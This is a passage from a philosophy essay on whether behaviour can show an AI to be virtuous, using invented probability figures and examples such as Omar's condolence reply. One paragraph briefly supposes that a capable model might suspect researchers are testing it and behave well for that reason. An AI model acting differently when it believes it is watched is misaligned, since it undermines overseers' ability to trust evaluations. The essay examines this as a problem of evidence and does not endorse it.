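Some philosophers would avoid questions about hidden states by judging everyone by what they do. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders did this for moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call this a "mind-less" morality because it requires no feelings or intentions.

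The standard is the same for everyone, and it would let us say that a piece of hospital software had done evil even if nobody could be blamed. But it treats everyone equally by making moral agency much easier to achieve. Coeckelbergh thinks Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold and so give up the common intuition that humans have a special relation to morality. Whether or not that intuition is right, their standard can't establish virtue, since the man who pushed the child out of the road because her wealthy father was watching caused as much good as Anna did.

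John Danaher accepts that inner states are what matter morally, but says that behaviour is enough evidence of them. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, first published in 2019, he defends what he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, if a robot behaves roughly like a being that we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He argues that we have no better evidence of other people's feelings than their behaviour, so we shouldn't demand more evidence from a robot.

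Danaher's argument concerns moral patients, but it is easy to adapt to virtue. If a robot behaved over many years as a kind person does, we should call it kind, since we judge people's kindness by their behavior. This standard is demanding. A pleasant reply to Omar wouldn't be enough, because a kind person also remembers that Omar's father has died, avoids a joke that would hurt him, and helps when no one will find out.

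Brophy uses behaviour for a more modest purpose, which is to decide whether a language model is fit for work with moral consequences, such as driving a public bus. He proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context, resistance to manipulation and openness to correction. He assumes that such systems are not moral agents, and asks only whether they reliably act roughly as a good human agent would. That may be all a transport company needs to know, but it would not settle whether the bus was really considerate.

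### Systems that have learned the signs

The best reason to ask machines for more proof of virtue is that many of them learned from people what virtue looks like. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including apologies, novels about loyal friends and advice about what to say to the bereaved. Its developers then usually train it further to give replies that people like. Such a system could produce a kind reply whether or not it had anything like kindness.

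In 2023, Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, two philosophers who study animal minds, raised this problem about consciousness, calling it the gaming problem. A language model that describes its suffering may be copying human descriptions from its training data, whereas a mouse that nurses a wound isn't copying a description of pain. This counts as gaming even if the system isn't trying to fool anyone. Birch and Andrews think we should look for deeper signs of consciousness in how a system works, and that research on animals could help identify them.

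Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about morality. A language model shows moral *performance* if it gives morally suitable answers, and moral *competence* if it gives them because of the considerations that matter morally. A high score for performance is poor evidence of competence when the suitable answer is also the one people write most often. Researchers therefore change small details in a case to see which ones affect the model's answer.

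Invented figures can illustrate the problem. Suppose Omar gets a kind reply from an agent he knows nothing about and had thought equally likely to be kind or unkind. Imagine 200 such agents, 100 kind and 100 unkind. If a kind agent would send such a reply with probability 0.9 and an unkind agent with probability 0.3, we would expect 90 kind agents and 30 unkind ones to send it. Since 90 of those 120 agents are kind, the reply raises the probability that Omar's agent is kind from 0.5 to 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75.

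Now suppose that the agent learned to write kind replies from millions of examples, so that even an unkind one would send such a reply with a probability of 0.85. Then 90 kind agents and 85 unkind ones send it, and the probability of kindness is 90 ÷ 175, or about 0.51. A kind agent is still as likely to send the reply as before, but Omar learns almost nothing from it because an unkind agent is now nearly as likely to send it.

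The same calculation works for people:

| Sender (all figures invented) | Chance of a kind reply if kind | Chance of a kind reply if unkind | Probability of kindness after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Colleague signing a card that everyone signs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Salesman who wants Omar's business | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI trained to write kind replies | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

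The calculation gives the same result for the salesman and the AI because it doesn't depend on what the sender is made of. People already reason like this about each other. In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) found in 14 studies with 9,360 participants that people consider someone less virtuous for doing good in public than in private. A public donor may want to help or may want admiration, and the donation is evidence of both motives.

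Apparent virtue in dogs needs checking too. A dog can't be imitating what people write about loyalty, but people have bred and rewarded dogs for behaviour that appeals to them. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether their owners scolded them, not on whether they had eaten a forbidden treat. Anyone who took that look as proof of remorse should have asked for better evidence, just as Omar should with the AI.

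### Evidence that is harder to imitate

With the same invented figures, it would take 20 kind replies from the AI to raise the probability that it is kind above 0.75, and only if each reply counted as separate evidence. Like a salesman's repeated compliments, the later replies would probably add little to the first, because a system that has learned to write one kind message has learned to write all 20.

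A different kind of evidence would be much stronger. Suppose the AI can help Omar with his father's paperwork only by doing worse on the task it is rewarded for, and has no sign that anyone will check. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a kind agent would help with a probability of 0.6 and an unkind one with a probability of 0.1. If the AI helps, the probability that it is kind rises from 0.51 to about 0.86. One act that an unkind agent would rarely perform can be stronger evidence of kindness than a thousand warm messages, so a demand for more proof may be a demand for better evidence rather than a greater quantity of it.

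Such evidence may be hard to get. A capable model might suspect that researchers were testing it, and behave well for that reason. But people can also behave well because they suspect someone is watching. Researchers can rerun a machine's decision and look inside it, which they can't do with a person's. So machines may face more doubt at the start, but researchers may also have more ways to resolve it.

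The gaming problem also affects evidence against machines. Developers can train a model to say that it is only a program and cares about nobody. If it would say this whether or not it cared, its denial, like a declaration of love, is weak evidence about whether it cares.

Someone who thinks a machine's kind replies are very weak evidence of its character can't consistently treat a single cruel one as decisive. Some people dismiss a chatbot's kind replies as imitation but take a cruel one as a glimpse of what it is really like, even though human writing contains plenty of cruelty to imitate too. In the example, 10 of the 100 kind AIs and 15 of the 100 unkind ones fail to send a kind reply, so a failure lowers the probability of kindness from 0.5 to 0.4. For the stranger with nothing to gain, the same failure would lower it to about 0.13.

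### When a higher demand becomes a bias

Asking a machine for more proof is fair when there is a specific reason to think the usual sign is misleading. Omar can say that the AI learned to write condolences from examples and would probably have written a warm one whether or not it had the virtue. He should then be just as careful with a human in the same position, such as the salesman. His reason also applies only to signs the AI could have learned to produce without the virtue, so it gives him no grounds for doubt when the AI gives up a reward to help him and nothing in its training taught it to.

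A critic might also doubt a machine's kindness because he thinks kind machines are rare, and this too can be reasonable. If he starts with a probability of 1% instead of 50%, a reply that would have raised Omar's probability to 75% raises the critic's only to about 3%. But he needs a separate argument for starting so low. Machines' ability to imitate kindness already explains why a kind reply is weak evidence, so if he also uses it to justify the 1%, he counts the same fact twice.

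His doubts become a bias when nothing could reduce them. In the calculation, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. The same thing happens less visibly if he finds a new excuse to dismiss each piece of evidence. When the AI writes kindly, he says words prove little and he would need to see it act. When it acts kindly, he says it was after a reward. When it helps even though it loses reward by helping, he says somebody must have programmed it to. Any of these could be true and worth checking, but he isn't waiting for proof if he never says what would satisfy him.

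A skeptic may reply that no evidence could persuade him, because a virtuous being has to be alive and the machine plainly isn't. His objection then doesn't depend on the machine's conduct, so he should stop asking it for proof and defend the claim that virtue requires life.

A critic of the letting agency's agent can avoid all this by saying in advance what would change his mind. He might choose a few tests of whether it really recognises danger. If the agent passed them and he still refused to call it "considerate", he would need to give a new reason. He should also remember that he believed Nadia after one afternoon, without testing her.
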